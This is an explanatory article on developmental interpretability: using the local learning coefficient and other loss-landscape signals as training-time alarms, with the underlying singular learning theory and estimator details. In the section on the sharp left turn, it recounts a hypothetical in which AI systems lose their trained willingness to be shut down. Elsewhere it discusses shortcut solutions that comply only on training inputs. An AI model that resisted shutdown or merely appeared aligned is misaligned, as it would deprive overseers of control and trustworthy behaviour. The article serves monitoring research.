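# Loss-Landscape Signals as Alarms for Internal Reorganization During AI Training

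## Why watch a training run for internal reorganization

Loss-landscape signals measure how a neural network's loss varies near its current parameters. Researchers in developmental interpretability, a young field, use them to detect changes in a network's inner workings during training, and some hope to use them as an alarm for changes that make a model dangerous.

The parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, and a large language model has many billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. A language model's loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, and the loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. Developers save copies of the parameters during training,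 called checkpoints. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

During training, a network can improve by adjusting the internal computations it already uses or by starting to produce its outputs with different ones. The second kind of change is a reorganization, and it may barely show in the loss curve.

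### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is the standard example. Modern language models are mostly transformers, layered networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. This requires a second head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position information about the token before it. The induction head uses that information to find the position right after the earlier A, and copies the token at that position. The rule works for any A and B, even in a string of random tokens.

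*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that, in those with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window the models became much better at using context, which the team measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) before the window and about 0.4 afterwards. It then held steady, and it was much the same for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which the passage repeats, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

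In small models, the induction heads almost certainly caused the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small attention-only transformers, the models lost nearly all the benefit of context. One-layer models normally never show the jump, but they did when the architecture was changed so that one layer could do what usually takes two. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, from about 15 checkpoints each, so something else that forms at the same moment could be responsible for part of the effect.

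In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) observed one part of a network taking over from another while the task stayed the same. They trained two-layer transformers to pick the right label from context, and the loss dropped suddenly to near zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Late in training, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, to 99.98 percent. At earlier checkpoints, the first-layer heads had been lowering the loss by themselves.

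Such a handover can involve parameter movement in only a few dimensions. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer on a simplified task never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found that 3 of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. They also bounded the time the head takes to emerge in this setting, which grows with the square of the context length. Training a full-size model is unlikely to be this simple.

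The formation of induction heads is also an easy reorganization to notice, because it leaves a visible bump in the ordinary loss curve. Olsson and colleagues stress that this is unusual. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change it. Better predictions on some tokens can also offset worse predictions on others, as partly happens with "Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter". If a reorganization mattered only in rare situations, there would be little reason to expect a bump.

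### Capabilities and alignment

Copying a repeated name is harmless, so the case for an alarm rests on a worry about alignment, which here means that an AI system is trying to do what people want.

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that some AI system will at some point become competent far outside its training data, in fields like physics and bioengineering, and that its good behavior will not carry over with its competence. This scenario is called the "sharp left turn". He reasons that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system can become generally competent in many ways. But that competence could serve many different goals, and no comparably strong force pushes the system toward the goals its developers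 want. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but the resulting humans wanted food and sex, and once they could reason well they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, by Byrnes, quotes at length a version of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute. In his version, training corrects a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss. But training doesn't correct a goal that fits the training signal on every case the signal covers and departs from it only elsewhere.

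Soares imagines a laboratory that successfully trains its systems to follow instructions in games, to let operators remove them, and to answer moral dilemmas well. Then the systems' capabilities leap, and they lose their trained willingness to be shut down because staying on is useful. Every measurement before the leap had looked good, and Soares expects real alignment metrics to improve similarly and "build a false sense of security". The laboratory would have needed to detect a value-relevant change, meaning a change in what a model pursues or avoids across situations, including ones its training data did not cover.

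Many people in the field reject the argument. Byrnes reviews the replies of Quintin Pope, who denies that human evolution is evidence for a sharp left turn, and Beren Millidge, who thinks alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Pope argues that humans pulled away from other animals because they could pass on ideas at high bandwidth, and that language models already absorb human ideas that way, so no comparable jump lies ahead. Byrnes answers that Pope has left out the ability to judge which ideas make sense and to build on those that do. He concludes mostly pessimistically, but grants that much depends on how autonomously future systems will learn. A commenter under Soares's post raised a different objection, asking why a system would not become very good at science well before it became good at pursuing goals coherently.

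For an alarm, when the reorganization happens matters as much as whether it happens. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry describes a scenario that unfolds "as an AI trains", and if that is right, developers can watch for it during training. The evolutionary analogy supports this timing less well than it seems to. People gave themselves new options by inventing condoms, but their drives had not changed. A model could likewise encounter new options after training, when its parameters are fixed, and measurements of the training run would not detect this.

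Developers can also look for trouble in a model's actions and written reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### The proposal of developmental interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability usually tries to reverse-engineer a finished network. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying how the network changes during training, much as an embryologist explains an organism by the steps of its development. Its unit of study was the phase transition, a sudden shift from one kind of internal configuration to another, and induction heads were one of its two motivating examples.

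Hoogland and colleagues took the mathematics from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. In such models, most of the probability can jump from one region to another when the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity changes. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes in real training are transitions of this kind. They acknowledged that a training run is a single point moving through the landscape, and that physics has no notion of a phase transition for one particle. They proposed that the two are linked because the same geometry shapes both the path of training and the jumps of the Bayesian learner.

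The basic aim of monitoring loss-landscape signals was to detect when structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the parameters, and place it among the structures already present, so that evaluators would know when and where to look. The larger hope was that developers could stop misaligned values or deceptiveness from forming, or abort the run. This hope was offered without an example of a detected value-relevant change, and the evidence then available concerned capabilities and toy models.

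In the comments, John Wentworth thought the idea had been undersold. Wentworth argued that change between transitions is slow enough to extrapolate, but extrapolation fails at a transition, so safety work most needs to detect transitions, even if most learning is gradual. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but extrapolation helps only someone who is already measuring the right thing, and values can drift slowly too. Daniel Murfet, a coauthor, added that training and test performance lag behind transitions. In the group's limited experience, measures from singular learning theory moved earlier, but Murfet did not know whether they moved early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

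Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways the program could fail. Few important structures might form in transitions, in which case an alarm would miss most of what matters. Transitions might happen almost constantly somewhere in the network, so the alarm would almost always be going off. Each transition might involve most of the network, so detecting one would not narrow the search. Or the resulting structures might be too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the whole model. Vanessa Kosoy, who liked the program, doubted in a later review of the post that phase transitions should be central to it and would have focused on generalization instead. Kosoy also noted that the theory did not yet connect the Bayesian learner to the algorithm that actually trains networks.

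Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, come closer to that emphasis. They start from the fact that two networks can perform equally well on the training data, compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. Standard tests cannot rule this out. They then give a reason why training might prefer the worse network. Human values are full of edge cases, so a network that has really learned them may need to be complex, while a shortcut that complies on most training inputs may have slightly higher loss and be much simpler. Let $\Delta\lambda$ be the extra complexity of the aligned solution, in units of the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure that is lower for simpler solutions. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the extra loss of the shortcut. To a good approximation, a Bayesian learner with $n$ data points prefers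 the shortcut as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

With invented values of 10 for $\Delta\lambda$ and 0.01 for $\Delta\ell$, the right-hand side is 1,000, and the learner prefers the shortcut until $n$ reaches about 9,100. It then jumps to the aligned solution. In this example the reorganization is an improvement, and the danger is that training stops before it happens. An alarm that responds to reorganizations would go off when the learner improved, but not while it was still using the shortcut.

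Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a small-model experiment in which ordinary training moved from a simpler to a more complex solution, as the Bayesian account predicts, but they have no general result that training behaves this way. They take seriously the possibility that alignment is more fragile than capability when the data change, and say that little is known yet from theory or experiment about which structures survive. Reinforcement learning is harder still, since the model's own actions help determine the data it learns from. They also consider the objection that trial and error will be enough to align future models, and reply that tinkering produced the steam engine, but safety at extreme pressures required thermodynamics. The comparison is a fair argument for wanting a theory, but it leaves open whether singular learning theory is the right one. In response to a second objection,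 that networks may be too hard to understand, they concede that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach.

### From a reorganization to an alarm

Someone who wants to use a loss-landscape signal as an alarm for value-relevant change depends on a chain of four links:

1. A reorganization occurs in the network.
2. The reorganization alters the loss landscape around the current parameters.
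3. The estimator registers the alteration. (Nobody can compute the shape of the landscape exactly for a large network, so any signal is an estimate with noise in it.)
4. The alteration bears on the model's values.

A loss-landscape alarm can miss a value-relevant change at any of three steps, and the misses accumulate. Suppose that 80 percent of value-relevant changes involve a reorganization, that 80 percent of those reorganizations alter the landscape, and that the estimator detects 80 percent of those alterations. The alarm then catches about half of the value-relevant changes. The share of alarms worth investigating depends separately on how often the detected alterations are related to values.

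A hit is a firing of the alarm while a value-relevant change is under way or about to begin. A miss is a value-relevant change during which the alarm does not fire, and a false alarm is a firing with no such change. A detector that fired as induction heads formed would correctly detect a reorganization, but the firing would count as a false alarm because the change was not value-relevant. A reported hit rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the testers counted all reorganizations or only value-relevant changes.

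Lead time is the number of training steps or tokens between the alarm firing and the harmful behavior appearing. It is negative if the behavior comes first. An alarm with no lead time may still be useful, since developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but they will have trained a harmful model before they find out. If developers compute the signal from saved checkpoints, the spacing of those checkpoints also limits lead time. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. They saved the large ones at intervals that doubled each time, so a change that began just after one checkpoint could go unseen until the run had taken twice as many steps.

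## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Neural networks often have large low-loss regions because many parameter settings produce the same outputs. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, $a$, and then by another, $b$. If the correct output is always zero, the network is correct whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. Its average squared error is proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is zero along the lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$.

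### The volume law

Let $w$ stand for all the network's parameters together, and let $\ell(w)$ be the population loss, the average loss over all the data that the source could produce. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum, meaning that no setting in some small ball around it has a lower loss. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds $\ell(w^*)$ by at most $\epsilon$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by the way this volume behaves as $\epsilon$ approaches zero:

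$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The multiplicity $m$ is a positive whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithmic factor disappears. The constant $c$ depends on the details of the landscape, including how steeply the loss curves upward. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem behind this law for any non-negative analytic function, meaning one that a power series describes exactly near each point.

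If $m$ is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. Lau and colleagues use this to explain why the LLC measures complexity. Specifying a smaller region takes more information, so each halving of the tolerance requires $\lambda$ more bits. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that a rough description of its parameters is nearly as good as a precise one.

### Exact cases

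With two parameters, the volume is an area that can be calculated by hand. The table uses the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, and each loss has its minimum of zero at the origin.

| Loss | Area where the loss is at most $\epsilon$ | LLC | Share of the square at $\epsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 0.008% |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | about $3.71\,\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 0.9% |
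| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\epsilon^{1/2}\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)$ | 1/2 | 5.6% |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | $8\epsilon^{1/4}-4\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/4 | 19% |

The first region is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so its area is proportional to $\epsilon$. In the second, each of the two parameters can move about $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the area is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$.

For $w_1^2w_2^4$, the condition is $|w_1|w_2^2 \le \sqrt{\epsilon}$. Every value of $w_1$ in the square satisfies it when $|w_2|$ is below $\epsilon^{1/4}$, which gives a strip of area $4\epsilon^{1/4}$. Outside the strip, the permitted range of $w_1$ narrows as $|w_2|$ grows, and these settings contribute the rest of the area. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the $\epsilon^{1/4}$ term dominates the total area, so the LLC is 1/4.

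*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the two-weight network's loss, $w_1^2w_2^2$, to show where the logarithm comes from. The low-loss region is a neighborhood of two crossing lines. Its area shrinks slightly more slowly than $\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the multiplicity is 2.

When the loss is a product of powers, like the last two examples, the coefficient is the smallest value of 1 divided by an exponent. For $w_1^2w_2^4$ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4. The multiplicity is the number of parameters that tie for the minimum. This rule is a special case of the general algebraic definition in Kurumadani (2026), *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. Other losses first need a change of coordinates that turns them into products of powers, with a correction for how the new coordinates stretch volume. A theorem guarantees that such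 coordinates exist, but finding them for a real network is hard. Mathematicians have exact values for a few kinds of small or linear network, and Kurumadani's results are mostly upper bounds.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions to the LLC add up. A parameter that enters as a square contributes 1/2, and one that enters as a fourth power contributes 1/4. An unused parameter contributes nothing. For example, adding an unused third parameter to $w_1^2+w_2^2$ turns the disc into a cylinder, whose volume still shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, so the LLC remains 1. Twice the LLC therefore works like a count of effective parameters. An ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions has an LLC of $d/2$, the largest possible value, and degeneracy lowers it.

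### Why a low coefficient does not mean a broad basin

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing a low-LLC solution as a wide, gently sloping basin, because the LLC does not measure curvature. Multiplying $w_1^2+w_2^2$ by 100 makes the basin much narrower, with an area of $\pi\epsilon/100$. But halving the tolerance still halves the area, so the LLC is still 1 and only the constant $c$ changes.

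The standard tool for measuring curvature is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At the origin, every second derivative of $w_1^4+w_2^4$ and of $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero, so any measure computed from the Hessian there gives the same result for both, although their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. We can use the Hessian to count the directions in which the loss does not curve, but not to distinguish directions in which the loss rises as a fourth power from those in which it stays constant.

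Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. This matters because one such change, rescaling a parameter, alters the sizes of the Hessian's entries without changing what the network does.

The definition has a practical weakness because it concerns the limit of vanishing tolerance. Suppose a parameter $w$ between −1 and 1 adds only $0.000001\,w^2$ to the loss. In theory it contributes a full 1/2 to the LLC, but at any tolerance above one in a million it behaves exactly like an unused parameter. Breadth can therefore affect LLC estimates, even though it is not part of the definition.

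Because the LLC is a single number, quite different landscapes can have the same value. For example, the losses $w_1^2+w_2^2$ (with $w_3$ unused) and $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ both have an LLC of 1. A network could move from one kind of solution to the other without any net change in the coefficient.

### The free energy formula

In singular learning theory, the LLC is also the price of complexity for a Bayesian learner. The learner's starting distribution is the prior. After seeing $n$ data points, the learner multiplies the probability of each parameter setting by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on those points, and rescales the total to 1. The result is the posterior. For a region $W$ of parameter space, the free energy is

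$$F_n(W) = -\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the prior. Regions with lower free energy hold more of the posterior, and a difference of 1 in free energy means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

Watanabe's formula describes the free energy when $n$ is large. Around a local minimum $w^*$,

$$F_n(W) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a remainder that does not grow with } n.$$

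Watanabe's survey *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives the same terms for a whole model. The rigorous proof is difficult, but the volume law explains the result. With $n$ data points, a setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ loses almost all its weight. The remaining settings occupy a volume of about $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ apart from the logarithmic factor. Taking minus the logarithm gives $\lambda\log n$. The volume law's constant $c$, which depends on the curvature, is part of the remainder.

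Calculating free energy directly takes a lot of compute. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe proved that a more practical criterion has the same expansion, and the usual LLC estimator is based on that criterion.

### The critical sample size

The formula explains the jump in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument, from a simple shortcut to a more complex solution that fits better. Let $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta\ell$ again be the differences in LLC and loss. Ignoring the smaller terms, the two solutions have equal free energy when $n\Delta\ell = \Delta\lambda\log n$, so the learner switches at the sample size $n^*$ that satisfies

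$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

The penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to $\log n$, so the better fit has the lower total penalty once $n$ is large enough.

For example, if $\Delta\lambda$ is 100 and $\Delta\ell$ is 0.05, the ratio is 2,000 and $n^*$ is about 19,800. At 10,000 data points, the simple solution's worse fit adds 500 to its free energy, while the complex solution's greater complexity adds 921 to its own, so the simple solution holds nearly all the probability. At 40,000 points, the two amounts are 2,000 and 1,060, and the complex solution holds nearly all the probability.

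Near $n^*$, each new data point shifts the balance by about 0.045 units. The odds favor the simple solution by roughly 90 to 1 a hundred points before the critical size, and favor the complex one by as much a hundred points after it. Nearly all the probability moves from one region of parameter space to another within about 1 percent of the sample size, even though neither solution has changed.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula in a case where each term can be calculated exactly. The network compresses six features into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. It represents each feature as an arrow in the plane, and in the important solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while the hexagon,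 which includes all six, has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819.

The simple condition puts the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 data points. But the hexagon has larger parameters, which the prior makes less probable. When Chen and colleagues included the constant term for this effect, the prediction rose to 601. They then sampled from the posterior and found the switch between 600 and 700, in good agreement with the corrected prediction. Terms that the short formula omits can therefore shift the critical size by about a third when $n$ is small. The free energy formula holds only for large enough $n$, and researchers have to find out how large by experiment.

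### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each small step from a random batch of data, rather than by Bayesian inference. The critical sample size is a number of data points, and no theorem converts it into a number of training steps. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explicitly decline to equate the two. If a run uses a fixed dataset throughout, the sample size $n$ never changes, yet the network can still reorganize.

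Chen and colleagues link the two processes with a conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that when ordinary training moves a network suddenly from one configuration to another, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some sample size. In their toy model, training paused near the same family of polygon solutions that organize the posterior. In all eight kinds of transition they recorded, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. Their free energy calculations supported a Bayesian counterpart for six and were inconclusive for the other two, whose counterparts would occur at small sample sizes. They started some runs at high-loss configurations to make transitions easier to see, so the experiment does not show how common transitions are.

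Under the hypothesis, a transition in the posterior need not occur during training. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability between distant regions, but gradient descent has to move through the space between them, where high loss may block it. For example, the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the posterior, never appeared in the training runs.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) includes such barriers by modeling the late stage of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that, for reasonable training settings, this process settles locally into a modified posterior that accounts for which regions the run can reach. This makes the conjecture more plausible, but the result concerns where training settles in the long run, while an alarm has to detect the moves along the way.

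The general question is still open, and Levine calls it central. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula from loss to reward, but still describes the link to gradient descent as conjectural.

### When the coefficient falls

Hoogland and colleagues found training stages in which the estimated LLC fell, both in a small language model and in a transformer trained on regression problems. Real training therefore does not always match the simple Bayesian account, in which every jump lowers the loss and raises the LLC.

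The theory has trouble explaining such stages. If the new solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, a Bayesian learner would prefer it at every sample size, so there is no critical size at which to switch. Chen and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to their hypothesis. The hypothesis could still hold in some cases because of the constant terms, for instance if the prior strongly favored the old solution, but the influence of these terms fades as $n$ grows. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss reduces the free energy. This explains why the new solution is preferable but not why training reaches it late, and they call a full explanation an open problem.

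One possible explanation is that gradient descent reaches the worse solution first and takes a long time to leave it. Cullen and colleagues give this account of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They describe the network as moving from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a general one with a lower LLC, while its training loss stays close to zero. The LLC determines which solution a Bayesian learner would favor, but when the network reaches that solution depends on the training dynamics.

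Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, suggests a mechanism for the drift. Larsson studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, started at a point where the training loss is zero. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the zero-loss settings form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the LLC is 1/2 on the line where $w_1$ is zero and 1/4 on the line where $w_2$ is zero. For losses of this form, Larsson argues heuristically that a process starting on the line with the higher LLC wanders along it until it reaches the other line, and then stays there. The LLC halves while the loss remains near zero throughout.

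For general analytic losses, Larsson proves a limit theorem that suggests the same drift toward lower-LLC regions when the learning rate is very small. The theorem does not prove that training converges to this behavior. Noise in real training also varies by direction, and the theorem excludes networks with non-analytic components, such as the common ReLU unit, which has a sharp corner at zero. Even so, it gives a reason to expect the LLC to fall while the loss is flat. An alarm that fired only when the LLC rose, as the simple Bayesian account would suggest, would miss these changes, and so would a developer watching only the loss curve.

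## Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

The standard LLC estimator, from Lau and colleagues, makes small random changes to a checkpoint's parameters and measures how much the loss rises on average. In a degenerate landscape, many of these changes barely raise the loss, so the estimated LLC is low.

### The estimator

The random changes come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each run of SGLD, or chain, starts at the checkpoint $w^*$ and repeats the update

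$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{s}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_b(w_k) + \gamma\,(w_k - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{s}\;\xi_k.$$

Here $s$ is the step size and $L_b$ is the loss on a random batch of $b$ examples. The first term in the brackets moves the parameters downhill on that loss, and the second pulls them back toward the checkpoint with strength $\gamma$. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_k$ to every parameter. If the steps are small enough and the chain is long enough, it should visit each setting $w$ with a probability roughly proportional to

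$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

This is a version of the Bayesian posterior that stays near the checkpoint. The inverse temperature $\beta$ rescales the amount of data, so that $\beta = 2$ would count every example twice. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\bar L - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss along the chain and $L_n(w^*)$ is the checkpoint's own loss. To save compute, Lau and colleagues average the batch losses that the gradient calculation produces anyway.

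The factor $n\beta$ comes from the free energy formula. With an effective sample size of $n\beta$, the complexity term is $\lambda\log(n\beta)$. Its derivative with respect to $n\beta$ is the average rise in loss, which is therefore about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. For example, with the one-parameter loss $w^2$ and no pull toward the checkpoint, the samples have variance $1/(2n\beta)$. This is also their average loss, so the estimate is exactly 1/2.

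### Choosing the settings

Hoogland and colleagues used these settings for their language model, a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters:

| Setting | Value | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $s$ | 0.001 | The chain does not settle, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it infinite |
| $n\beta$ | about 21.7 | The chain samples settings with much higher loss | The chain needs tiny steps and takes far longer |
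| Localization $\gamma$ | 100 | The chain escapes to a region of lower loss | The pull drowns out the loss |
| Batch size $b$ | 100 | The gradients are noisy | The batch does not fit in memory |
| Number of chains | 20 | The average is noisy | The cost rises |
| Steps per chain | 200 | The chain does not settle | The cost rises |

Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting. They check it with a test from a slower sampler, in which the probability of accepting a step falls as numerical error grows. SGLD accepts every step, but the average of this probability still indicates how large the errors are. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95, and a lower value means the steps should be smaller. (Their written guide has this direction reversed.) Larger models usually need smaller steps and longer chains. In tests on linear networks, they used a step size of $5\times10^{-7}$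 and 10,000 steps for a thousand parameters, and a step size of $2\times10^{-8}$ and 50,000 steps for 100 million.

Elliott and colleagues note that $n$ and $\beta$ affect the estimator only through their product. The theoretically recommended inverse temperature is $\beta = 1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,400 for a million examples. Hoogland and colleagues found that such a strong gradient term requires a step size so small that the noise barely matters, which then requires larger batches and longer chains. They replaced $n\beta$ with $b/\log b$, where $b$ is the batch size, which gives 21.7 for a batch of 100.

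This substitution changes what the estimator measures. With a multiplier of 21.7, an estimate of 50 means that the sampled settings have on average 2.3 nats more loss than the checkpoint, which is enough to severely damage a language model. With a multiplier of 72,400, the same estimate would mean a rise of 0.0007 nats. The practical estimator can therefore sample settings with much higher loss than the checkpoint, whereas the LLC's definition shrinks the allowed rise in loss toward zero.

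Hoogland and colleagues advise making $\gamma$ as small as possible without letting chains escape. The pull lowers the estimate because it stops the chain from exploring directions in which the loss rises slowly. For the loss $w^2$, the estimate becomes $n\beta/(2n\beta+\gamma)$. With $n\beta$ at 21.7, this is 0.15 when $\gamma$ is 100 and 0.49 when $\gamma$ is 1, compared with a true value of 0.5. The error is larger in flatter directions, so the estimate depends on curvature although the true LLC does not.

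The batch size seems to matter less. Hoogland and colleagues found that changing it made a negligible difference in a smaller transformer trained on regression problems. For the language model, the largest batch that fitted in memory was 100. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a small network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two gave similar estimates, and SGLD was much faster.

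Each chain's loss climbs as the chain moves away from the checkpoint, then levels off. Including the early climb in the average makes the estimate too low, so researchers often discard the first part of the chain, called the burn-in. For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 percent of each chain for their linear networks.

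Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so that the chains always receive the same batches and noise. Neighboring checkpoints then share much of their random error, which cancels when they are compared. This made the LLC curve smoother without changing its overall shape. The smoothness can be misleading, though, because results from a single seed don't show how much the estimate would vary with another.

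### The cost

Each checkpoint of the language model needs 20 chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 gradient steps. The whole training run took 50,000, so measuring 13 checkpoints takes more steps than the training did. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on an A100, a data-center chip, to cover all the checkpoints. Lau and colleagues trained a model of the same type and size and estimated its LLC once, at the end of training, in about half an hour on one A100.

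Running fewer chains saves a lot of time. Hoogland and colleagues did this for repeat runs of the language model and needed only about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's AI chip. They also report that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

### How chains fail

Hoogland and colleagues diagnose problems by plotting the running estimate against the number of steps in the chain. A healthy trace rises and then levels off. If the gradient term is too large for the step size, the trace shoots upward, sometimes until the computer can no longer represent the numbers. If the steps are too small, the trace is still climbing when the chain ends. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate.

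A chain can also escape to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint. The running estimate then falls, and it becomes negative if the average loss drops below the checkpoint's own. A negative estimate is a clear sign of failure because a true LLC cannot be negative, but an escape that only lowers the estimate is easier to miss. A stronger pull, smaller steps or a shorter chain can each prevent escapes. However, a stronger pull may outweigh the effect of the loss, and smaller steps or a shorter chain may keep the chain from exploring enough. Lau and colleagues prefer to keep $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, and to reduce the step size while lengthening the chain.

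Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues checked theirs on some earlier checkpoints. In experiments with ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues kept the settings fixed and removed negative and diverging estimates by hand. These estimates were too rare to change the curves. An alarm would need a rule for handling them, since a sampling chain might fail because the network is changing quickly.

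### Checkpoints that are not local minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in mid-training is usually not at one. The loss still slopes downward in some directions, which a sampling chain can follow. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising for the method to work at all far from a minimum.

Hoogland and colleagues defend this mainly on empirical grounds. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate values at parameters found by ordinary training, which are only approximately minima, and Chen and colleagues obtained sensible values throughout the training of their toy model. Hoogland and colleagues' own estimates were also stable throughout training when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current parameters, and leave the theory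 as an open problem.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what happens on a plain slope. If the loss is exactly linear with gradient $g$, the chain settles a little way downhill, and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

A gradient of length 1 would give about −4.7 with the language model's settings and about −471 with $\gamma$ at 1. This is why a strong pull produces stable estimates. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same pull also hides the flatter directions that the LLC is supposed to detect.

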